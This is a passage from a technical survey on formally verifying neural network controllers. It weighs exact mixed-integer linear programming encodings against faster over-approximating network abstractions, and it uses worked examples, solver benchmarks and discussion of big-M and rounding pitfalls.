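# Mixed-integer programming versus cheaper network abstractions for verifying neural network controllers: speed and limits of scale

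## What has to be proved about a neural network controller

A neural network controller reads the state of a physical or simulated system at each time step and chooses an action. Engineers often train such controllers by reinforcement learning, in which the network improves by trial and error in response to rewards. Verifying a controller means proving mathematically that the system stays out of a set of unsafe states. The proof has to cover infinitely many states, so a verifier groups them into regions and analyses the network region by region. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can do this analysis exactly, but it is slower than network abstractions, which give less precise answers.

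### The control loop

A standard example is the inverted pendulum. A pole pivots around one end, and the controller has to keep it upright by pushing it left or right. The state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity. The push is weak, so the pole can recover only while it is within a certain angle of upright. Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a version with three actions (push left, push right, do nothing) and treated a state as safe if the pole could still recover from it.

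At time step t the network reads the state s(t) and chooses an action, written π(s(t)), where π stands for the controller or "policy". A model of the system, E, then gives the next state:

s(t+1) = E(s(t), π(s(t)))

The network reads the new state and the loop repeats. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, treat the controller and system as a single map from each state to the next. Verification then concerns what happens when this map is applied repeatedly. The model E is an assumption, so a proof about its equations applies to a real pendulum only as far as the equations describe it.

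Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. Bacci and Parker's controllers use the ReLU function, max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Their 2022 pendulum network has two hidden layers of 64 such neurons. The output layer produces one number for each action. A deterministic controller takes the action with the highest number, while a probabilistic controller converts the numbers into probabilities and samples an action from them.

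ReLU makes the network piecewise linear. While no neuron switches between "off" (output zero) and "on" (output equal to input), the network's output is a linear function of the state, which is easy to analyse. Switching makes the analysis harder because each combination of on and off neurons can give a different linear function. With 128 neurons there are 2^128 combinations in principle, although far fewer can occur when the network has only two inputs.

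### Finite horizons and unlimited time

The horizon is the number of time steps over which safety must be proved. A controller is safe over a horizon of T steps if, from every permitted starting state, the states s(0), s(1), …, s(T) all lie outside the unsafe set. If the model includes disturbances, such as sensor noise or gusts of wind, this must hold for every disturbance the model allows. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) calls this the avoid property and pairs it with a reach property, which requires every run to enter a goal set at some point. The reach property matters because a controller can satisfy the avoid property trivially, for example by always braking so that the car never runs into the one ahead.

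*Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) uses a pendulum benchmark from an annual competition for verification tools. The angle starts between 1.0 and 1.2 radians and the angular velocity between 0.0 and 0.2. The network has two hidden layers of 25 neurons and outputs a turning force directly instead of picking from a list of actions. The horizon is 20 steps of 0.05 seconds, and the angle must lie between 0 and 1 from step 10 to step 20.

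Safety over unlimited time drops the time limit T and requires that no run ever enter the unsafe set. Bacci (2021) argues in the doctoral thesis *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a system is truly safe only if it avoids danger however long it runs. A proof for unlimited time would also show that the learnt behaviour stays safe beyond the maximum length of the training runs.

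Verifiers usually follow a system forward in time, step by step. According to *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a verified drug-delivery system, this method can cover only a finite period because approximation errors compound from step to step. A proof for unlimited time also needs an invariant, a set of states that the system cannot leave once inside.

### Why testing is not enough

A test run follows the system from one starting state. Bacci and Parker's 2022 pendulum may start at any angle between −0.05 and 0.05 and any angular velocity in the same range, which gives infinitely many starting states. A tester could sample this range on a grid with a spacing of 0.001, which takes 101 × 101 = 10,201 runs. The same grid over four variables, the number needed to describe a pole balanced on a moving cart, takes about 104 million. Bacci did something similar, enumerating every state to three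 decimal places to compare with a method based on regions. The comparison stops after six time steps because enumeration over longer horizons took more than five hours.

Testing every point on a grid would still leave the states between those points unexamined. The chosen action depends on which output is largest, so it can switch abruptly between neighbouring states, and a failure may occur only in a very small region of the state space. Li and colleagues conclude that safety-critical uses require guarantees that empirical testing alone cannot provide.

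Testing can, however, disprove safety, since a single run that enters the unsafe set is enough. For example, Akinwande and colleagues list the competition's pendulum specification among those that do not hold, which means no verifier could have proved it. They cross-checked this result by sampling trajectories.

### Abstract states and reachable regions

An abstract state is a region of the state space that stands for every concrete state inside it. Whatever a verifier proves about the region holds for all of these states, even though there are infinitely many. The simplest shape is a box, which has one interval per variable, such as all pendulum states with an angle between 0.02 and 0.03 and an angular velocity between −0.01 and 0. Octagons and more general polyhedra add slanted faces and can fit a set of states more closely. Abstract states come from abstract interpretation, a theory that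 Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s for analysing computer programs.

A verifier can use abstract states for reachability analysis, which Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems* as checking whether a model that starts from given initial states will reach given unsafe ones. They point out that continuous states or switching between modes of behaviour can make this problem undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every instance of it. Practical tools therefore compute approximate sets of reachable states, as the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains.

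The computation begins with one or more abstract states that together contain all the starting states. For each abstract state, the verifier computes successors, which are regions guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach in one time step under a given action. It checks the successors against the unsafe set, then repeats the process from them until it reaches the horizon.

In the competition pendulum, for example, the new angle after one step equals the old angle plus 0.05 times the angular velocity. If the starting box covers angles from 1.0 to 1.2 and velocities from 0.0 to 0.2, the new angle must lie between 1.0 and 1.21. The new velocity depends on gravity, friction and the force that the network applies, so the verifier has to find the range of forces the network can output anywhere in the starting box. It can then bound the new velocity, and the two intervals form the box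 for the next step.

### Over-approximation and false alarms

The new box contains every state the pendulum can reach, but also some it cannot. The pendulum reaches an angle of 1.21 only from the corner of the starting box where the angle is 1.2 and the velocity is 0.2, and starting from that corner leads to exactly one new velocity. But the box pairs 1.21 with every velocity in its range. A set that contains all the true behaviours and possibly some impossible ones is called an over-approximation.

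Because the computed regions over-approximate the states the system can reach, showing that none of them touches the unsafe set up to the horizon proves that no real run does either. If a region overlaps the unsafe set, the overlap may contain a real failure, or it may contain only states that the system never visits, which makes it a false alarm. Akinwande and colleagues label an overlap "inconclusive" and stress that it does not imply that the system is unsafe.

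When a result is inconclusive, a verifier can cut the region into smaller pieces and analyse each separately, or use a shape that fits better. Either remedy takes more time. Errors also compound, because each step starts from the enlarged region that the previous step produced.

### Two questions about each abstract state

If the controller picks from a finite list of actions, computing successors means finding which actions the network can choose somewhere in the region and where each of these actions can take the system.

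Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, answered the first question with a test for each action. Their verifier, MOSAIC, adds a layer to the network so that the output is negative wherever the network chooses that action and positive wherever it does not. MOSAIC then computes a lower and an upper bound on this output over a whole box. If the upper bound is below zero, the network chooses the action everywhere in the box. If the lower bound is above zero, it chooses the action nowhere in the box. If zero lies between the bounds, the test is inconclusive, so MOSAIC halves the box along its longest side and tests each half.

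The second question concerns the equations of motion more than the network. MOSAIC applies the equations to intervals instead of single numbers. The computed successor must contain the true next state for every concrete state in the region. The competition pendulum has no list of actions, so the first question is about the range of forces instead, as in the worked step above.

The number of possible actions determines how much work remains, because the verifier has to follow each one. If two actions stay possible at every step, one starting region leads to 2^7 = 128 regions after seven steps, before the verifier splits any regions.

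### Bounding the probability of failure

When a system involves chance, even a good controller may have some probability of failing. In Bacci and Parker's 2020 experiments, the actuators were faulty, and an action took effect twice in the same time step with probability 0.2. In their 2022 experiments, the controller chose its actions at random. Both times, they sought an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon, which they computed by arranging the abstract states into one of two mathematical models.

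A Markov decision process is a model with a finite number of states, each of which offers a choice of options. Each option has fixed probabilities for the next state, which depend only on the current state and the option. In MOSAIC, the network can behave differently in different pieces of an abstract state. Each piece is represented by an option, because the abstract state does not determine which piece the real system is in.

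An interval Markov decision process replaces each single probability with a range, such as 0.3 to 0.6. Bacci and Parker needed these ranges for probabilistic controllers, because the chance of a push to the left can differ between states in the same region. Verification therefore starts by finding how low and how high the probability of each action can be within a region.

In either model, the verifier computes the worst case over all options and, if the model uses probability ranges, over all probabilities within them. Bacci and Parker proved that the result is never lower than the true probability of failure. For the pendulum with faulty actuators, this upper limit was zero over seven steps for some starting regions, which proves those regions safe for that horizon.

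Here, a false alarm is an upper limit on the probability of failure that is too high. In one of Bacci and Parker's 2022 tests, on a ball that a paddle has to keep bouncing for 20 steps, boxes gave a limit of 0.63. With the other settings unchanged, octagons gave 0, which proves that the ball is safe for those 20 steps, so the whole 0.63 was over-approximation. The shape of the regions was only part of the cause. To save time, the verifier was also merging each new region into any earlier one that contained it. With merging switched off, boxes gave 0.006.

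### Rival approaches and the cost of a proof

Verifiers differ mainly in how they answer the question about the network. One approach writes the network exactly as a MILP, with a 0-1 variable recording whether each ReLU neuron is on or off, and passes the problem to an optimisation solver. Another computes a set that contains all the network's possible outputs without using such variables, for example by passing intervals or linear bounds through the network layer by layer. A verifier can also combine the two, starting with quickly computed bounds and splitting the problem into cases only where those bounds don't settle the answer. Akinwande and colleagues make a similar distinction for whole control loops. Their "combinatorial" solvers encode the network and the equations of motion together as MILPs, while their "propagative" solvers carry reachable sets forward through time. Bacci and Parker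 have used both a network abstraction, in MOSAIC, and MILP, in the 2022 method.

Under any of these approaches, the total time is roughly the number of abstract states multiplied by the average time per state. Bacci and Parker report that MOSAIC built about 160,000 abstract states for the pendulum over seven steps in roughly 50 minutes, or about 19 milliseconds per state with everything included. In the 2022 work, too, building the model took most of the running time, and solving it took little. Some of its pendulum experiments ran past the three-hour limit, which Bacci and Parker attributed to both the high number of abstract states and the time the MILP solver needed.

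The dispute between exact methods and faster but less precise ones is largely about this product, because changing one factor tends to change the other. A precise analysis can rule out actions and keep successors small, so even if it is slow, it may save time overall by leaving fewer regions to examine. A fast analysis can process many more regions in the same time, but its looser answers may create regions faster than it can process them. Bacci observed in the thesis that the MILP method processed abstract states orders of magnitude more slowly than the earlier network abstraction, but warned that the two set-ups were only remotely similar. This comparison concerns the time per state and does not show how many states each method would need for the same proof.

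## The case for exact mixed-integer encodings

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function under linear constraints. A mixed-integer linear program also requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Variables restricted to 0 or 1 can record which ReLU neurons are on, so the program can describe a ReLU network exactly. The highest and lowest outputs a solver finds over a region are then values the network really produces there, apart from rounding errors. An exact encoding also rules out every action the network never chooses in a region, which removes one source of false alarms.

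Supporters of MILP also value completeness. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call a verifier complete if, given enough time, it can settle any query about the network by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. An incomplete verifier works with an over-approximation of the network's outputs and may leave some queries open however long it runs. A complete verifier also leaves queries open under a time limit, but the user can settle more of them by raising the limit.

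For a controller, this guarantee applies to each time step separately. After the first step, the region being checked may contain states the system never reaches, so an exact answer about the network can still lead to a false alarm about the system.

### Encoding one neuron

Let x be the input of a ReLU neuron and y = max(x, 0) its output. Suppose that over the region in question x lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u. The encoding adds a binary variable a and four inequalities:

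- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ x − l·(1 − a)

If a = 0, the neuron is off. The inequality y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces y = 0, and y ≥ x then allows only inputs that are zero or negative. The remaining inequality becomes y ≤ x − l, which excludes nothing because x is never below l.

If a = 1, the neuron is on. The last inequality becomes y ≤ x, which together with y ≥ x forces y = x, and y ≥ 0 then allows only non-negative inputs. The inequality y ≤ u·a becomes y ≤ u, which excludes nothing because x never exceeds u.

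The encoding therefore allows exactly the pairs of x and y that a ReLU neuron produces. Many versions use one large constant M in place of both u and −l, which is why the technique is called "big-M". Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, which is already linear, so repeating the four inequalities for every neuron encodes the whole network.

### A network with two neurons

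A small example is the network

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

for x between −1 and 1. The input of its first neuron ranges from −1 to 1, and the input of its second neuron from −1.5 to 0.5. Either neuron can be on or off, so the encoding needs two binary variables, a1 and a2. They have four combinations, of which three can occur:

| a1 | a2 | Values of x allowed | f(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 to 0 | 0 |
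| 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | x |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | none, since x would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5 | – |

The exact range of f is therefore 0 to 0.5.

### Putting the network and the dynamics together

A MILP can also contain the equations of motion. Suppose that f is a controller whose output pulls a system back, so that the next state is x − f(x). A verifier that bounds the two terms separately uses only the ranges of x, from −1 to 1, and f(x), from 0 to 0.5, and computes that the next state lies between −1.5 and 1. Both ranges are exact, but they don't capture how f(x) depends on x. The output f(x) reaches 0.5 only when x is at least 0.5, so the next state actually lies between −1 and 0.5. A MILP that contains both the network and the equation for the next state finds this range, because the same variable x appears in both.

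Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, used such a joint encoding to compute successors. Their abstract states are template polyhedra, whose faces point in directions the user fixes in advance. A direction δ assigns a weight to each state variable, and δ·s is the weighted sum for a state s. In their cruise-control example, a network makes a car accelerate or brake as it follows another car moving at constant speed. One of the directions measures the gap between the cars, which is the lead car's position minus the follower's.

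For one direction δ and one action, the problem has this form:

- maximise δ·s′, where s′ is the next state
- the current state s lies in the abstract state
- the network's inputs equal the observed variables in s, plus any sensor error that the model allows
- the big-M inequalities hold for every neuron
- the output for the chosen action is at least as high as every other output
- s′ follows from s and the action under the equations of motion, plus any disturbance that the model allows

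If the maximum is h, then δ·s′ ≤ h gives one face of the successor, and solving the problem for every other direction in the template gives the rest. For the cruise control, maximizing the negative of the gap gives the smallest gap that can arise in one step from any state where the network chooses, for example, to accelerate. If the network doesn't choose a given action anywhere in the region, the same constraints have no solution and the verifier drops that action.

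The verifier repeats this for each action and for each case of the dynamics. In another example, a bouncing ball has one set of equations for flight and a second for hitting the ground. With two actions, two sets of equations and the four directions of a box, one region needs up to 16 maximisations.

The result is the tightest polyhedron with the chosen directions that contains the reachable states for that action and case. When the equations are linear, the only over-approximation in a step comes from this shape. Bacci and colleagues also tried analysing the network separately. They computed ranges of inputs for which it chooses each action, then used these ranges as conditions in the system model. This failed on every controller they tested, which supports the joint encoding, although they describe the alternative as naive.

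A MILP cannot represent non-linear equations directly, so Bacci and colleagues replaced them with a lookup table. They divided the range of the relevant variables into cells and used interval arithmetic to compute, for each cell, an interval that contains every possible result. Each cell has a binary variable, and the constraints select exactly one cell and restrict the result to that cell's interval. Because the result can lie anywhere in the interval, only the network is encoded exactly in such systems. Smaller cells give tighter bounds but add more binary variables. For a pole on a cart, the table covers the pole's angle and angular velocity. Dividing each into ten intervals would give 100 cells and so 100 binary variables, in addition to up to 128 for the network's neurons.

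Probabilistic controllers introduce another approximation. Bacci and Parker (2022) used the big-M encoding to find the minimum and maximum of each network output over a region. The controller turns these outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which is nonlinear because it uses exponentials, so they had to bound each output separately and then combine the bounds. The resulting range of probabilities can be wider than the true one because different outputs may reach their extremes at different states.

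### How a solver finds the answer

MILP solvers use branch and bound to avoid trying every combination of on and off neurons, which would be infeasible for most networks. They split the problem into cases, compute a bound for each, and split a case further only if its bound does not settle it.

To maximise f, a solver first lets a1 and a2 take any value between 0 and 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This gives a linear relaxation, an ordinary linear program that is much easier to solve. Its maximum is 0.75, at x = 0.5 and a1 = 0.75. A real neuron is either on or off, but the relaxation includes all the real behaviours, so the true maximum is at most 0.75.

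The solver then branches on a1:

- With a1 = 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and the maximum of the relaxation is 0.
- With a1 = 1, the first neuron outputs x and the maximum is 0.5. The solver can reach it at x = 0.5 with a2 = 0, which is a real behaviour of the network.

The solver has now shown that f reaches 0.5 and cannot exceed 0 in the branch with a1 = 0, so it discards, or "prunes", that branch without trying any values of a2 there. Finding the maximum took three linear programs. The solver finds the minimum the same way. The relaxation gives −0.25, and branching on a2 raises this to the true value of 0.

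Many queries need even less work. If safety requires only that f stay below 0.8, the first relaxation already proves it. Tjeng and colleagues point out that the solver's upper bound is valid throughout the search, so a user who stops early still has a sound, though possibly loose, bound. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

### Why bounds on the neurons matter

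The constants in the encoding strongly affect how much a solver can prune. Suppose M = 10 replaces the bounds −1 and 1 for the first neuron of f, and −1.5 and 0.5 for the second. The relaxation then has a maximum of 5.25 instead of 0.75. Branching still finds the correct answer of 0.5, but a solver prunes a branch only when its bound is low enough, so in a network with many neurons loose bounds leave far more branches to explore.

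Tighter bounds can also remove binary variables. If x lies between 0.1 and 0.4, the first neuron of f is always on and the second is always off, so neither needs a binary variable and f(x) is x. Only unstable neurons, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the region, need one. A verifier that works with small abstract states will therefore often have far fewer binary variables than neurons.

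Tjeng and colleagues compute the bounds in stages. They start with interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose, and stop there if it already shows that a neuron cannot switch. Otherwise they solve a linear program for a tighter bound. The extra work on bounds can save time overall by making the final MILP easier to solve.

They measured the effect on a network with 4,804 ReLU neurons that recognises handwritten digits. For each test image, the verifier had to decide whether changing every pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could make the network choose a wrong digit. These are the average times per image:

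| Version of the verifier | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 3.52 |
| Linear programs for all bounds, without interval arithmetic first | 7.77 |
| Bounds computed over all possible images, not only those near the test image | 57.96 |
| Larger of −l and u used for both bounds of a neuron | 4,598.15 |

The third figure leaves out about an hour of preparation that the verifier needs only once. Most of the time in the last row was spent computing bounds, but the time to solve the final MILP also rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

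### What MILP verifiers achieved

With these improvements, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, the leading complete verifier at the time, which combines logical reasoning with linear programming. For 4.38% of the test images, they found a variation that the digit network misclassified, and they proved that the remaining images had none. No one had previously determined this figure exactly for a digit classifier under changes of that size. They also compared exact results with the bounds from several incomplete verifiers on small networks not specially trained for robustness. In one type of test, the best incomplete verifier could guarantee less than half the true safe distance around an image.

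The largest network tested had 107,496 ReLU neurons, and the solver reached its 20-minute time limit on only 0.31% of the images. That size is less remarkable given that only about 1,900 of the neurons were unstable on average. Completeness is of little use when a query takes longer than the user can wait. On a network with 500 neurons, about 298 of them unstable, the solver ran out of time on 16% of the images, including 372 for which an incomplete verifier had found a proof.

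Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) showed in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* that even the best values of l and u leave some slack in the relaxation. For example, a neuron might apply ReLU to x1 + x2 − 1.5, where x1 and x2 are each between 0 and 1. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, the sum is −0.5, so the true output is 0. The big-M relaxation still allows an output of 0.25 there, because it depends only on the sum, not on the individual inputs. Adding the inequality y ≤ 0.5·x2 excludes that output while keeping every true output of the neuron.

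This slack can grow with the number of inputs. If a neuron adds up 64 inputs, each between −1 and 1, the relaxation can allow an output of 32 where the true output is 0.

Anderson and colleagues worked out the full set of such inequalities for a ReLU neuron whose inputs lie in a box. Adding all of them gives the tightest possible relaxation of that neuron. The set has one inequality for every subset of the inputs, far too many to write down, so the solver starts with the big-M encoding and adds only inequalities that its current solution violates. Finding the most violated one takes time proportional to the number of inputs. The tightness guarantee covers only single neurons, so the relaxation of a whole network can still be loose.

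On 100 queries about a digit classifier with 692 ReLU neurons, the new inequalities cut the average time (a type of geometric mean) from 1,233 seconds with the plain big-M encoding to 174 seconds. The plain encoding failed to finish within 30 minutes on 79 of the queries. In a second network, trained with a penalty on large weights, bounds alone showed that 73.1% of the neurons could not switch between active and inactive, compared with 27.8% in the first network. The average time with the new inequalities was 9 seconds. Training can therefore affect solving time as much as the encoding does.

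The equations published by Bacci and colleagues use a single M for all neurons and none of these additional inequalities, so MILP may not have to be as slow as Bacci later observed. However, the gains were measured on image classifiers, and how large they would be for a small controller is still unknown.

### When M is too small

An overly large M slows verification, but a proof can be wrong if M is too small. Bacci and colleagues describe M as a sufficiently large upper bound on the values a neuron can take. Bacci wrote in the thesis that this value could come from known bounds or be "found empirically".

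If M = 0.3 for both neurons in f, for example, the encoding allows each neuron's input to range only from −0.3 to 0.3. This restricts x to between −0.3 and 0.3 for the first neuron and between 0.2 and 0.8 for the second. Only values of x from 0.2 to 0.3 satisfy both restrictions, so the solver finds that f ranges from 0.2 to 0.3 instead of from 0 to 0.5. It gives no warning, because it has correctly solved the problem it was given. A verifier could then wrongly report as proven that f never exceeds 0.4, although f(0.5) = 0.5.

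Trying several values of M cannot rule this out, for the same reason that testing cannot prove safety, but interval arithmetic can. It produces valid bounds for every neuron over any bounded region with little computation.

Unbounded regions are harder to encode. In their cart-pole experiment, Bacci and colleagues used a template that bounds only the pole's angle and angular velocity, so the cart can be anywhere. But the network also takes the cart's position and velocity as inputs. If a neuron has a nonzero weight on the position, its input is unbounded over such a region, and no finite M can cover every state. The published encoding would then leave out very distant positions, unless the software handled them some other way.

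### Rounding errors

A MILP encoding is exact for real numbers, but computers store most numbers with limited precision. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 10^17 and then subtracting 10^17 gives 0. Such errors can arise both when the network runs and when the verifier checks it. When two outputs are nearly equal, rounding may lead a deployed controller to choose a different action than it would under exact arithmetic. The solver may also discard a branch that contains a real failure because rounding made the branch's bound slightly too low.

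Solvers also accept small violations of the constraints. Suppose a solver treats any value within 0.00001 of a whole number as whole, and M = 100,000. A binary variable a = 0.00001 then counts as 0, but the inequality y ≤ M·a allows an output of 1 from a neuron that is supposed to be off. This error adds behaviour that the network doesn't have, which can cause a false alarm but not a false proof. Keeping constants such as M small reduces the error, and Tjeng and colleagues report that their tighter encoding greatly improved numerical behaviour as well as speed.

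Rounding can also lead to false proofs. In *Fooling a complete neural network verifier*, Zombori, Banhelyi and colleagues pointed out that a complete verifier's guarantee holds only if the network uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic and the verifier is reliable. They showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors to make such a verifier give wrong results, with the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues as their main target. An engineer who checks a controller trained in-house has less to fear from a deliberate attack, but harmful rounding errors could still occur by accident. Bacci and Parker solved their 2022 problems with Gurobi, a commercial solver that uses floating-point arithmetic, so their guarantees hold only if rounding did not hide a failure.

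Faster abstraction methods have the same weakness. Most leading verifiers compute bounds on the network's values layer by layer, and Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a significant gap between these verifiers' theoretical soundness and their floating-point implementations. The problem is easier to fix in these methods, however, because a program that passes intervals through a network can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. A MILP solver is harder to protect against rounding errors at every step because it performs long chains of calculations in which each result affects later choices.

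A mixed-integer encoding can model the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, does this bit by bit for networks that run on processors with only integer arithmetic. This removes the mismatch between the ideal and the deployed network, but the answer still depends on the solver's numerical precision.

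Analysing the floating-point code of an ordinary network is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general-purpose software verifiers on 912 such tasks. In its basic configuration, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750 tasks. CBMC gave 371 correct answers and 121 wrong ones.

### Checking the solver's proof

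Another way to deal with solver errors is to have the solver write down its reasoning so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For the claim that f never exceeds 0.5, the proof has two cases. Let y1 and y2 be the outputs of the two neurons, so that f = y1 − y2:

- If a1 = 0, then y1 ≤ 0. Since y2 ≥ 0, it follows that y1 − y2 ≤ 0.
- If a1 = 1, then y1 ≤ x. Since y2 ≥ x − 0.5, it follows that y1 − y2 ≤ 0.5.

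The checker only has to combine these inequalities, which it can do with exact fractions. Any rounding errors the solver made while searching for the proof do not matter, as long as the finished proof is correct.

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, explain why proving a verifier's answer correct still takes a lot of computation. A verifier can show that a property is false by giving an input that violates it, which anyone can check by running the network. A proof that the property is true has to cover every branch of the search. Marabou, a verifier that splits cases and solves linear programs much as a MILP solver does, can produce such proofs, but their size can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Recording a proof also uses memory and requires the verifier to switch off some of its optimisations.

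Elboher and colleagues propose shortening the proof by first merging similar neurons into a smaller network that over-approximates the original. The complete proof must then show that the smaller network satisfies the property and that its outputs contain all those of the original. If the smaller network is too loose an approximation, the verifier refines it and tries again. The researchers describe this as work in progress and had not yet measured how much it shortens the proofs.

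## The case for cheaper network abstractions

Verification rarely requires the exact range of a network's outputs. Suppose a controller's score for braking minus its score for accelerating lies between 2 and 5 everywhere in a region. A method that takes less computation than an exact one might give a range of 0.1 to 9. This is almost three times as wide as the true range, but it is still entirely above zero, which proves that the controller never accelerates in that region.

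If the reported range includes zero, the verifier can split the region in two and analyze each half, which usually gives tighter ranges. Abstraction therefore saves time whenever many rough analyses together take less time than one exact analysis.

### Three meanings of "network abstraction"

In this comparison with MILP, a network abstraction is a set that contains every output the network can produce over a region of inputs. The verifier can compute this set quickly, without using integer variables or changing the network.

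Other researchers use "network abstraction" to mean replacing the network with a smaller one. Elboher and colleagues do this by merging similar neurons, as does the tool DeepAbstract. Any verifier, including one based on MILP, can then analyse the smaller network.

In *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) use "network-abstraction algorithms" to mean complete solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou, which are exact but slow. They class interval and linear bounds, along with MILP, as "value abstraction", so their term excludes the low-compute enclosures described here.

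### Intervals

The cheapest enclosure gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. Suppose that the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r. If the layer has weights W and constants b, its weighted sums lie within

W·c + b ± |W|·r

where |W| is W without its minus signs. ReLU then turns a range from l to u into a range from max(l, 0) to max(u, 0), and the verifier moves on to the next layer.

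One pass of interval analysis takes about twice as much computation as running the network once. Bacci and Parker's pendulum network has 128 hidden neurons and 4,416 weights, so analyzing one region takes about 9,000 multiplications.

Interval bounds can be loose because they don't account for neurons sharing the same input. In the previous section's example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1 and the second's between 0 and 0.5, so intervals give a range of −0.5 to 1 for f. The exact range is 0 to 0.5. An output of −0.5 is impossible because the first neuron outputs 0 only when x is at most 0, and the second outputs 0.5 only when x is 1.

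How much they lose also depends on how the network computes its function. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, describe a way of building step-shaped functions that allows f to be rewritten as

f(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(x))

Here the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, the outer one between 0 and 0.5, and f between 0 and 0.5, which is its exact range. Engineers can make use of this by training a network to have tight interval bounds. Baader and colleagues warn that such training severely reduces accuracy.

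### The triangle relaxation

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, introduced a tighter enclosure in a verifier called Planet. For an unstable neuron with input x between l and u, the output y satisfies three inequalities:

- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ x
- y ≤ u·(x − l) / (u − l)

These lines form a triangle, the smallest convex shape that contains the graph of ReLU over that range. Liao and colleagues prove that letting the binary variable in the big-M encoding take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle, provided that the encoding uses l and u as its constants.

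In f, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5 for the first neuron and 0.25x + 0.25 for the second. These inequalities bound f between −0.25, at x = 0, and 0.75, at x = 0.5. This range is narrower than the one from intervals because both neurons' inequalities contain the same x.

Planet starts with interval bounds and uses them to build a linear program for the whole network. It then minimises and maximises each neuron's value to get tighter bounds, and therefore smaller triangles, and can repeat the process. It also adds the property being checked to the constraints, so the bounds cover only behaviour relevant to the query. Each round requires solving two linear programs per neuron, or 256 for the hidden neurons of the pendulum network.

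### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN, which Baader and colleagues describe as mathematically identical, avoid linear programs by keeping only one line above and one below each ReLU. The upper line is the same as in the triangle. The lower line is λx, with slope λ between 0 and 1.

When each neuron is bounded by one line above and one below, the verifier can work backwards by substitution. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each neuron with one of its lines, and continues until only the network's inputs remain. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line for neurons with positive coefficients and the lower line for neurons with negative ones. The result is a linear function of the inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to calculate.

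For f, substitution gives

f(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − λ(x − 0.5)

With λ = 0, the upper bound is 1, no better than with intervals. With λ = 1, it is 1.5, which is worse. With λ = 0.5, the terms in x cancel and the upper bound is 0.75, the same as the triangle's. The lower bound depends on the slope for the first neuron, and the best slope, 0.25, gives a lower bound of −0.25.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for good slopes without risking a false proof. Many do this with gradient methods like those used in training, and Akinwande and colleagues describe the resulting bounds as competitive with linear programming. In *Evolving Abstract Transformers for Gradient-Guided, Adaptable Abstract Interpretation*, Gomber, Banerjee and Singh (2026) apply a similar search to ordinary programs and reach the most precise invariants up to 3.2 times faster than existing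 tools.

The verifier needs bounds on each hidden layer before it can draw that layer's lines, so it repeats the substitution for every layer. This takes roughly 42,000 multiplications on the pendulum network, about ten times as many as running the network once.

Linear bounds also work for activation functions that are not piecewise linear. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, covers tanh, sigmoid and arctan as well as ReLU. A MILP can represent these functions only approximately.

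### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope is the set of points formed by starting at a centre and adding a multiple, between −1 and 1, of each direction in a fixed list. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that zonotope methods in effect bound each ReLU above and below with parallel lines. This makes them less precise than linear bounds with well-chosen slopes. For f, zonotope methods give a range of −0.5 to 0.875.

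Zonotopes are still useful for control because linear equations of motion map one zonotope exactly to another. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the CORA verifier uses them to verify both standalone networks and closed-loop controllers.

A star set also has a centre and directions, but any linear constraints can apply to its multipliers, so it can represent any bounded convex polyhedron. At an unstable neuron, a verifier can split the star into an "on" piece and an "off" piece, or enclose both pieces with the triangle. Splitting is exact but may double the number of stars. Finding a star's bounds requires solving linear programs.

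### Splitting the input region

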